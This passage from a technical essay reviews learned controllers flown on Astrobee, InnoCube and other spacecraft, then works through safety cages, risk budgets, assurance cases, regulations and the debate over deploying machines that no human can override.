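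Letting a policy adapt a few parameters, or update a memory while its weights stay fixed, is defensible when engineers can describe the likely changes and the machine can survive the errors it makes while identifying them. Evidence from simulations strongly favours this over a frozen controller for a satellite with a weak or reversed thruster, as long as the adaptation is backed by a deadline and a hard limit.

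Changing the weights freely during the run requires a setting where mistakes do little harm, such as the soft robot's walled platform. It may also be justified as a last resort, when the frozen policy is failing and no fallback can save the machine. The team should decide before launch whether to allow this last resort and write down the conditions for it, because triggering it by mistake could destroy a machine whose fallback still works.

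## What learned controllers flown in orbit have shown

Only a few learned controllers have steered satellites or robots in orbit. Engineers trained the policies described here on the ground and froze their weights before flight. Most of these policies faced little risk of a damaging collision, because a small satellite usually has nothing nearby to hit and a robot inside the space station moves slowly. The flights are therefore better evidence about the sim-to-real gap than about irreversible mistakes.

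### Eight manoeuvres on the space station

Astrobee, the free-flying robot on the International Space Station, is a cube 30 centimetres across that moves with electric fans. For the APIARY experiment, the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced its standard motion controller with a learned policy. The network receives the robot's velocity, rotation, and distance and angle from the goal, and it outputs a force and a torque. It has only two hidden layers of 64 neurons because it had to fit in less than a megabyte of the robot's memory.

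*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes training the control policy on 10,000 simulated robots at once. The team used a curriculum of 22 levels that got harder as the policy improved. At the first level, the goal was always the same short distance away. Later levels varied the goal's position and orientation. They also varied the robot's mass, because the team did not know whether the robot would carry a payload in flight. In simulation, the trained policy brought the robot within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of the goal in 92% of trials, compared with about 10% for a policy trained without the curriculum.

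The team next tested the policy on a real Astrobee that floated on air bearings over a granite table. The robot drifted sideways and rotated more than it should have, but stayed within the tolerances, both with and without a robotic arm attached.

On 27 May 2025, the team had about seven minutes on the station. The robot undocked, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre and flew to a point in front of its dock. The first docking attempt then failed. The position error exceeded the limit set for the policy, so an onboard check switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. The robot returned to the point in front of the dock, and an operator started a second attempt, which succeeded during a loss of signal.

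Chapin and colleagues could not establish why the first attempt failed. They suspect that the robot misjudged its position, possibly because the station moved. If so, the backup was exposed to the same fault, because the standard controller uses the same position estimate. The backup may have worked anyway because holding still in open space probably needs less accuracy than docking.

The laboratory's press release omits the failed docking. In *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space*, Winget (2025) writes that the algorithms "performed flawlessly on their first attempt" within five minutes. Someone approving a similar machine would learn more from the failed docking, because it was the only time in the flight that the fallback had to work.

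One failure in eight says little about the policy's true failure rate, p. If the manoeuvres were independent and equally difficult, the 95% upper limit on p would be the value at which the chance of one failure or none drops to 5%:

(1 − p)⁸ + 8p(1 − p)⁷ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 47%. The result is also compatible with the simulations. A policy that fails 8% of the time has about an even chance of failing at least once in eight tries.

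But docking was the only manoeuvre that ended in contact, and it failed in one of two attempts. Those two attempts alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 97%.

### A satellite that turned more slowly than its simulation

The LeLaR controller on InnoCube, a German nanosatellite, turns the satellite to a commanded orientation using three reaction wheels. When a wheel spins up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. Once a second, the controller's neural network receives 39 numbers, including the current and previous orientation errors, wheel speeds and rotation rates, and sets a torque for each wheel. The two successive states provide information about how the satellite is responding.

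Djebko and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation and rewarded it most for getting within about 1 degree of the target. They used domain randomisation, varying the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% and adding sensor noise based on measurements in a vacuum chamber.

After the launch, the team tightened the safety limits. On 30 October 2025 it flew the existing network, which had never trained with those limits. The satellite took 114 seconds to settle, meaning the error on every axis fell below 1 degree and stayed there for at least 15 seconds. The team then trained the network for another billion steps with the new limits and a penalty for turning too fast, and flew this version in December.

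The real wheels behaved worse than the simulated ones. They had start-up delays of up to 20 seconds and could stop responding to commands for several seconds near zero speed. Their readings were also unreliable at low speeds, and one reading jumped by about 185 rpm while the satellite's motion stayed the same.

On 17 December, the satellite made seven turns in a row. They took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, compared with 14 to 38 seconds when the team simulated them from the same starting conditions. The last six turns were identical, and the simulator predicted 36 to 38 seconds for each, underestimating the settling times and missing nearly all of their variation. With a 60-second limit, all six would have passed in simulation, but four would have failed in orbit.

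Once the satellite had settled, it pointed about as accurately as in simulation. Djebko and colleagues chose not to correct the simulator with flight data, to test whether the policy could cope without it. The policy did cope, but this task tolerates delays. While a wheel isn't responding, the satellite keeps drifting, and the policy corrects the error later.

### What the Safety Cage allows

On InnoCube, software called the Safety Cage monitors the learned controller. It limits each wheel's speed and acceleration, and shuts the controller off if the satellite rotates faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. Faster rotation could strain the flexible antennas and interfere with communications and solar charging.

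Conservation of angular momentum gives the fastest rotation that the wheel limits allow. If the satellite and its wheels start at rest,

satellite's rotation rate = wheel speed × (wheel inertia / satellite inertia).

Each wheel has an inertia of 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ kg·m². The last column of the table is calculated from the inertias in the LeLaR paper, not measured.

| Axis | Satellite inertia | Wheel speed limit | Fastest rotation from rest |
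|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0428 kg·m² | 1,500 rpm | 11.9°/s |
| Y | 0.0422 kg·m² | 1,500 rpm | 12.1°/s |
| Z | 0.00985 kg·m² | 700 rpm | 24.2°/s |

The wheel limits alone keep the satellite below 20 degrees per second on the X and Y axes, but not on the Z axis, because the satellite is long and thin and turns easily about its long axis. A Z wheel speed of about 580 rpm is enough to reach 20 degrees per second, so that axis needs the separate check on the satellite's rotation. The team first set the Z wheel's limit at 500 rpm, which would have capped the rotation at about 17 degrees per second. Raising the limit to 700 rpm gave the policy more room but removed this second layer of protection.

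At the highest permitted wheel acceleration, the satellite's rotation about Z speeds up by 3.5 degrees per second every second. If the monitor runs once a second, as the control loop does, the satellite could be rotating at about 23 degrees per second before the shutdown.

The calculation also holds only if the satellite starts from rest. In one December run, the satellite was already rotating at about 6 degrees per second around its Z axis when the manoeuvre began. In the worst case, the wheel could have raised this to about 30 degrees per second.

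When the Safety Cage shuts the controller off, the satellite stops sending commands to the wheels and later switches them off. This passive fallback is safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all of its long sides and generates power even while tumbling.

This fallback can itself set the satellite spinning, because a wheel that has absorbed momentum from outside disturbances returns it to the satellite when it stops. If the satellite is still while its Z wheel turns at 700 rpm, switching that wheel off could make the satellite spin at about 24 degrees per second. The limit on wheel speed therefore also limits how much spin the fallback can add.

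The Safety Cage never had to intervene during the experiments. This is encouraging evidence about the policy, but it means the shutdown has not been tested in flight. Operators can change the limits by radio, so they could test the shutdown by lowering the rotation limit until an ordinary turn exceeds it.

### The comparison with the standard controller

Djebko and colleagues ran the same two sets of manoeuvres with InnoCube's standard controller, which calculates each torque from the orientation error and the rotation rate. The learned controller settled within 1 degree in all 13 manoeuvres. The standard controller did so in only five, but settled within 2 degrees in all 13.

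The comparison doesn't show that learned controllers are better than conventional ones. The satellite's original mission never required accuracy finer than 17 degrees, so its engineers had put little effort into tuning the standard controller. The learned controller had trained for exactly the 1-degree target used in the comparison. The standard controller also gave smoother commands, and in the repeated turns where it did settle, it took 66 to 74 seconds, within the learned controller's range. Djebko and colleagues present the standard controller as a reference, not a direct competitor.

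The accuracy figures are also relative, because InnoCube has no star tracker and the team calculated each turn by adding up gyroscope readings. An error in those readings would affect the controller and the measured accuracy in the same way, so it would go unnoticed.

On a fair reading, a policy trained only in simulation met its training target on real hardware, despite faults that were not in the simulation. Nobody has compared it with a standard controller tuned for the same target. On Astrobee, where the standard controller was already accurate, the learned policy did worse. If the manoeuvres were independent, 13 successes out of 13 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 21%, by the zero-failure bound. But they took place on two days with the same three wheels, so the real uncertainty is larger.

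### A learned first draft of a route

Stanford researchers gave machine learning a smaller role on Astrobee. The robot plans its routes with an optimiser, which starts from a rough path and refines it until it meets the safety constraints. The researchers trained a model on thousands of earlier solutions to suggest a better starting path, known as a warm start.

The team ran each of 18 routes on the station twice, once with the learned suggestion and once without. Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* reports that the suggestions made planning 50% to 60% faster, especially in cluttered spaces and tight corridors. The obstacles were virtual, so the robot could not collide with them.

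The optimiser enforces the constraints whatever the model outputs, so engineers can base the safety argument on the conventional part of the system, as they can with runtime assurance. A poor output should make the optimiser take longer without making the robot less safe, provided that the robot can wait for it to finish.

### Safeguards that could only watch

In July 2026, the Air Force Research Laboratory announced that a neural network had steered a small satellite within a single orbit, without human intervention (*AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit*, 2026). Its monitor, called a watchdog, and its runtime assurance systems, called guardrails, ran in "shadow mode", so they showed how they would have responded but could not change anything.

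*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same flight. The network chose orientations and the satellite's conventional attitude controller carried them out, so the network did not control the reaction wheels directly. The network's task was to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

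These two goals began to conflict as the Sun moved towards the chosen direction. After about 1,250 seconds, the network let the sensor point more than 30 degrees away from its target, which kept it clear of the Sun. The watchdog's score had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

That is a useful amount of warning, but the score estimated the chance of meeting both requirements at once, so it could not distinguish a harmless loss of pointing from a dangerous turn towards the Sun. If a low score had triggered a backup controller, the satellite might have replaced a policy that was doing the right thing. One event is also too few to estimate how often the watchdog misses failures or raises false alarms. Shadow mode is an easy way to collect that evidence, though it can't test the switch to a backup.

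Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations but only ten tests with the network on the flight processor and eight that added the satellite's control board and reaction wheels. The processor tests revealed an error in the calculation of the commanded orientations and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. In each of these tests, a simulated satellite responded to the network's commands. Replaying recorded sensor data would not have revealed the second problem, because recorded data does not change in response to commands.

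The simulations usually matched the flight to within 5 degrees. The largest differences came while the satellite was settling after big turns, where InnoCube's simulator also did worst. However, Hobbs and colleagues made this comparison after the flight, using the actual starting conditions. They consider an exact prediction beforehand nearly impossible, so a team should plan for a range of outcomes.

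In August, Shield AI (2026), an American defence company, announced that its Hivemind software had run on a satellite belonging to NOVI Space. Over 24 hours, the satellite carried out 189 commands from Hivemind, which balanced tasks such as taking images against battery charge and pointing. A separate program, Sedaro's SAFE, used an onboard model of the spacecraft to approve each command before the satellite executed it.

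The announcement does not say whether a learned policy made these decisions, so it is weak evidence about learned control. It also leaves out how many commands SAFE rejected, and readers cannot tell without that number whether SAFE prevented mistakes or approved everything.

### What people could still do

People kept some control in all of these tests, though sometimes only before and after the run.

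| Test | What people could do during the run | What they could do after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy on Astrobee | Start the second docking attempt, but not intervene during the loss of signal | Try again |
| Learned route suggestions on Astrobee | Abort a run | Repeat it, or use a backup robot |
| InnoCube during a radio pass | Send commands for up to about 12 minutes | Reset the controller or load another network |
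| InnoCube running a command list | Nothing, for up to 15 minutes | The same, at a later pass |

No human intervened on the Air Force satellite, but someone may have been able to. On the NOVI satellite, the operator verified and validated the operations, and SAFE checked the individual commands.

InnoCube's unsupervised runs come closest to the case where nobody can override the machine, although the satellite would still have needed its operators if the Safety Cage had triggered a shutdown.

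### Docking without a monitor

Spacecraft can damage each other when they dock, so a failed attempt may be irreversible. Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, trained a policy in simulation for a small refuelling spacecraft. Their design would fly as a single network with 75,273 parameters and "no supervisory monitor".

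The policy has to respect 17 limits during training, including a cone-shaped approach corridor and a maximum closing speed that depends on distance. If it breaks one, the simulator ends the trial with a probability that depends on how badly it broke the limit. The researchers phased in this rule over the first half of training while tightening the requirements for a successful capture.

In simulation, the policy captured the other spacecraft in 78.7% of trials, with a spread of 21.1 percentage points. A conventional controller that followed a planned approach captured the spacecraft in every trial but broke limits on 33.1% of steps. The policy's overall violation rate was a third of the conventional controller's.

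Neither result is good enough for a spacecraft with one attempt. Training discouraged the policy from breaking the limits but did not prevent it, and the policy missed about one capture in five. The capture rate alone also doesn't distinguish misses that may be harmless, where the spacecraft drifts past and can try again, from collisions with the target.

The failed docking on Astrobee ended safely because an onboard check detected the error and a different controller took over. The refuelling spacecraft would have neither safeguard unless its engineers added them, though leaving out the monitor does save computing time and remove a possible source of false alarms. To find out whether the learned policy is needed at all, the engineers could put a safety filter on the conventional controller, which already docks every time, and test whether it still does so when the filter enforces the limits.

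## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

Whoever approves a launch usually receives proofs, test reports and simulation results, none of which covers the whole run. An assurance case, known as a safety case in rules for driverless cars, organises them. It states a claim about the machine, gives an argument for it, lists the evidence behind each step and records the remaining doubts.

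Suppose a drone has to carry medicine across a lake once, with nobody able to take over. Its team claims that the chance of a crash is at most one in 1,000 if the wind stays below 10 m/s, and supports this with five narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt still standing |
|---|---|---|
| The low-level controller stays within 1 metre of its commanded height | Closed-loop proof | The model may leave out gusts near the far shore |
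| The altimeter is accurate to within 2 metres | Test: 300 flights without a larger error | Only 20 of the flights were over water |
| The drone always has enough charge to reach a shore | Runtime bound: a shield enforces the battery rule | Cold weather may reduce the battery's capacity |
| The monitor detects at least 95% of the policy's errors in time | Test: simulated errors, and some staged on the real drone | The policy may make errors that nobody simulated |
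| The backup lands safely in at least 98% of takeovers | Test: 150 takeovers over a field without a crash | The backup has never taken over above water |

The altimeter is the biggest worry. The zero-failure bound puts its failure rate at no more than about 1% based on 300 clean flights, but the bound for flights over water is about 14%, based on only 20 clean flights. The team can fly more often over water, add a different kind of altimeter, or accept the uncertainty and tell whoever approves the flight.

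A reviewer also has to look for missing claims. The drone could hit a power line even if all five claims were true, because none of them is about obstacles.

### A risk budget

A risk budget combines the claims about the policy, the monitor and the backup into one number. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous error in 1% of crossings, the monitor misses 5% of those errors, and the fallback fails in 2% of the cases where it takes over. If every missed error ends in a crash, the drone can crash in two ways:

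- The monitor misses the error: 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%.
- The monitor detects the error but the fallback fails: 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02%.

The total is 0.069%, within the limit of 0.1%. Multiplying all three rates would give 0.001%, which is 69 times too low, because a fallback can't help if nothing triggers it. Halving the monitor's miss rate would reduce the total to about 0.045%, which is lower than the 0.05% that would remain even with a perfect fallback.

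Industrial safety standards use a more general formula for risk. Hess and colleagues summarise it as the rate of hazardous behaviour multiplied by the probabilities that the behaviour leads to a critical event, that nothing brings the event under control, and that severe harm results. For the drone, the monitor and fallback together leave 6.9% of errors uncontrolled. If a pilot on the shore could rescue the drone in nine out of ten of those cases, the total risk would fall to 0.007%. Without a pilot, the team has to reduce the risk tenfold some other way or accept the higher risk.

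This budget leaves out false alarms, which occur in about 6% of crossings at the rate assumed earlier for the drone's monitor. If the fallback takes over each time and fails 2% of the time, false alarms add 0.12% to the total, more than everything else combined. The fallback probably fails less often when nothing was wrong, but the team has to measure this. The total stays within 0.1% only if the fallback fails after no more than about 0.5% of false alarms.

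Splitting up the risk makes it much easier to test. To support the three rates, each with 95% confidence, the team needs 299 crossings without a policy error, 59 errors that the monitor catches and 149 successful takeovers. Confirming a total risk of 0.069% directly would take about 4,340 crossings without a crash. But the smaller amount of testing is enough only if it is valid to multiply the rates.

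### One fault that defeats every layer

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one applies to the cases that remain after the previous step. The 5% has to be the monitor's miss rate for errors the policy actually makes on this crossing. If the team measured it on staged errors with a working altimeter, it is weak evidence of how often the monitor misses errors caused by a broken altimeter.

Suppose the policy, the monitor and the fallback all use the same altimeter, and it reads too high in 0.2% of crossings. The policy then descends too far and the monitor doesn't detect it. This adds 0.2 percentage points to the total, raising it to about 0.27%, almost four times the original figure, although all three rates are still correct for flights with a working altimeter. Making the monitor and the fallback ten times as reliable would only reduce the total to about 0.21%.

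A second altimeter of a different type helps much more. If the monitor and backup use it and handle altimeter faults as well as they handle other errors, 6.9% of those faults still end in a crash. The total drops to about 0.083%, back within the limit.

Weather can weaken several layers at once, just as a shared part can. Fog may obscure the policy camera's view, hide the danger from a monitor that uses another camera, and leave the backup with no visible place to land. The team should therefore review the operating envelope as well as the parts list, and check which layers each condition would weaken at the same time.

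### What current rules ask for

The standard that most closely fits this kind of machine is ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which is for uncrewed aircraft. It covers runtime assurance for functions that developers cannot certify in the usual way, including machine learning. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

ASTM F3269 requires the designer to calculate the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it, and to use the system only in those conditions. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover unfamiliar conditions. The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and give the recovery function only data that has passed validity checks. The standard allows monitors to use different methods and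 inputs but doesn't require it, so a team whose monitors share a sensor could comply and still have to address that sensor in its own safety assessment. A human may act as the recovery function, but the standard doesn't require this.

Regulators of crewed aviation have moved more slowly. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance for machine learning that assists or works with people, which assumes that a person is present. A proposed new issue of the guidance adds reinforcement learning and cases where the human user may be "not present during the operation".

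EASA also put a first proposal for rules out for consultation in 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace. The first proposal follows the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight, including, where appropriate, a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely. A machine that nobody can reach would need another way to meet that aim.

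The United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted two matching texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains that manufacturers must show, in a safety case, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) adds that no single validation method is enough, so regulators expect simulation, track tests and road data together.

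One of the texts, Regulation No. 185, is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official told AFP he expected it to take effect in January 2027. The other text, which applies to countries such as the United States and China, is a template that is not binding in a country until that country writes it into its own law. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

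The UN texts don't assume that a human can take over. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* says they cover both features that need a person ready to resume driving and features that work without one. Even with the first kind, the car must bring itself to a safe state if the person doesn't respond. An amendment proposed in June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers describe how a feature responds to failures, including its redundancy and the diversity of its systems, and document the limits of each simulation tool.

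UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition came out in 2023, also requires a safety case and applies to vehicles without a human driver. It does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the developer and the reviewer still have to agree on one.

Manufacturers must also monitor and report on their cars' performance after deployment, as UN News (2026) describes. This makes sense for a fleet, because the first thousand cars can reveal a fault before the next thousand leave the factory. A single-use machine has no later copies that could benefit, so its team must resolve before launch the doubts that a car maker could leave to monitoring.

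The European Cooperation for Space Standardization published a handbook on machine learning in 2024. Like the organization's other handbooks, it offers guidance rather than binding requirements, so it cannot be used to require an override or to justify leaving one out.

US weapons policy concerns human judgement more than human takeover. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and weapons must have demonstrated their performance under realistic conditions. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. A weapon without a radio link can still comply by ending the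 engagement. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms.

The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, so teams should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 version. Also in June 2026, a Senate committee approved a draft bill that would write the requirement for human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

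Ordinary robots face the strictest requirement. Safety standards for industrial and service robots require an emergency stop and human override (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing Embodied Agents*). A factory arm without either one would not comply, however good its assurance case.

### The dispute over deploying without an override

Some engineers would refuse to deploy any machine that nobody can override. They can point out that automatic safeguards only cover failures that somebody anticipated. Qin and colleagues built a separate software layer that checks a robot's actions, monitors the robot as it works and can hand control to a person. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96% of unauthorised actions. But when conditions drifted during a task, the robot still continued unsafely 22% of the time, compared with 100% without the layer. A person might catch some of the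 remaining failures, and a pilot on the shore doesn't depend on the drone's altimeter.

This argument is convincing only if the person can act in time. For a Mars lander, a rule that requires an override would either ban the mission or produce an override that nobody could use in time. The second outcome is worse, because the team may count the override as protection in its risk budget.

The opposing view is that a machine without an override is acceptable wherever human intervention would be slower or worse, since people are fallible too. In its example of a ground-collision system like Auto GCAS, ASTM treats the pilot as the untrusted part. War on the Rocks argues that, for weapons, what matters is the human judgement that authorises force before deployment, especially when militaries expect to fight without reliable communications.

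If an operator is too slow to use an override, the override won't help, but that doesn't show that the machine is safe, and sometimes the right answer is not to launch. The time available to the operator also depends partly on the design. A rover that stops before every difficult slope gives its operators time to answer, and a drone that flies more slowly gives a pilot longer to react. Before the team gives up the override, it should have to show that it couldn't create enough time for an operator to use it.

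Researchers also disagree about what kind of evidence should count. Hess and colleagues argue for safety mechanisms backed by proofs because rare events make testing impractical. They cite estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of miles of tests to show that it meets a commonly required level of safety. A machine that gets only one run can't collect anywhere near that much test data.

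Yet requiring regulators to see a proof of everything would rule out almost any machine that relies on a camera. F3269 is a workable compromise that places the strict requirements on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, and lets the policy remain unproven. The difficulty of proof remains wherever the monitor itself needs to recognise a pedestrian.

Others would accept statistics that compare the machine with a human or a conventional controller, as the UN texts do when they use a careful human driver as the benchmark. Their best argument is that refusing to deploy can also cause harm. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers as their record suggests, keeping them off city streets until someone proves them safe would lead to more injuries.

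A single-use machine has no such record, and the comparison is only as useful as the baseline is strong. A learned lander should have to beat the conventional software that has already landed on Mars, because beating a controller that nobody had tuned for the task, as on InnoCube, would prove little.

The lack of an override should not by itself rule out deploying a machine that gets only one run, but the team should have to account for it in the risk budget. That means showing how much risk an override would have removed and what now removes that risk instead. As with safety filters, the team should prefer a proof where one is possible. Where none is, it has to rely on statistics, and a small number of trials can justify only a modest claim.

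### Findings that should stop a deployment

The team should agree on its risk limit and its reasons to stop before it sees the final results, because both are easy to relax when a launch date is close. Stopping need not mean cancelling. The team might narrow the operating envelope, add a sensor or switch to a conventional controller. Any one of these findings should be enough:

1. A person could intervene in time, or could if the machine moved more slowly, but the team left out the override to save money or effort.
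2. A conventional controller can do the task about as well.
3. Some phase of the run has no safe state, and the backup can't finish that phase by itself.
4. One sensor, processor or power supply can disable both the policy and the backup, or hide the danger from the monitor.
5. Neither the machine nor its launch team can measure whether conditions are inside the operating envelope.
6. A verifier ran out of time on a property that the safety argument needs.
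7. Someone changed the policy, the monitor or the hardware after the final tests, and nobody has repeated the checks that the change affects.
8. The real machine behaved differently from the team's predictions, and nobody can explain why.
9. Nobody has tested the switch to the fallback on the real hardware.
10. The total risk exceeds the limit when the team uses the upper limit for each rate instead of its best estimate.
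11. The plan for dealing with an open doubt depends on somebody noticing a problem during the run.

If the lake drone uses one altimeter for everything, it fails the shared-sensor requirement. It also fails the total-risk requirement, because 20 flights over water can't rule out an altimeter that gives wrong readings on one crossing in ten. The drone should not be deployed until it has a second kind of altimeter and has made many more flights over water.
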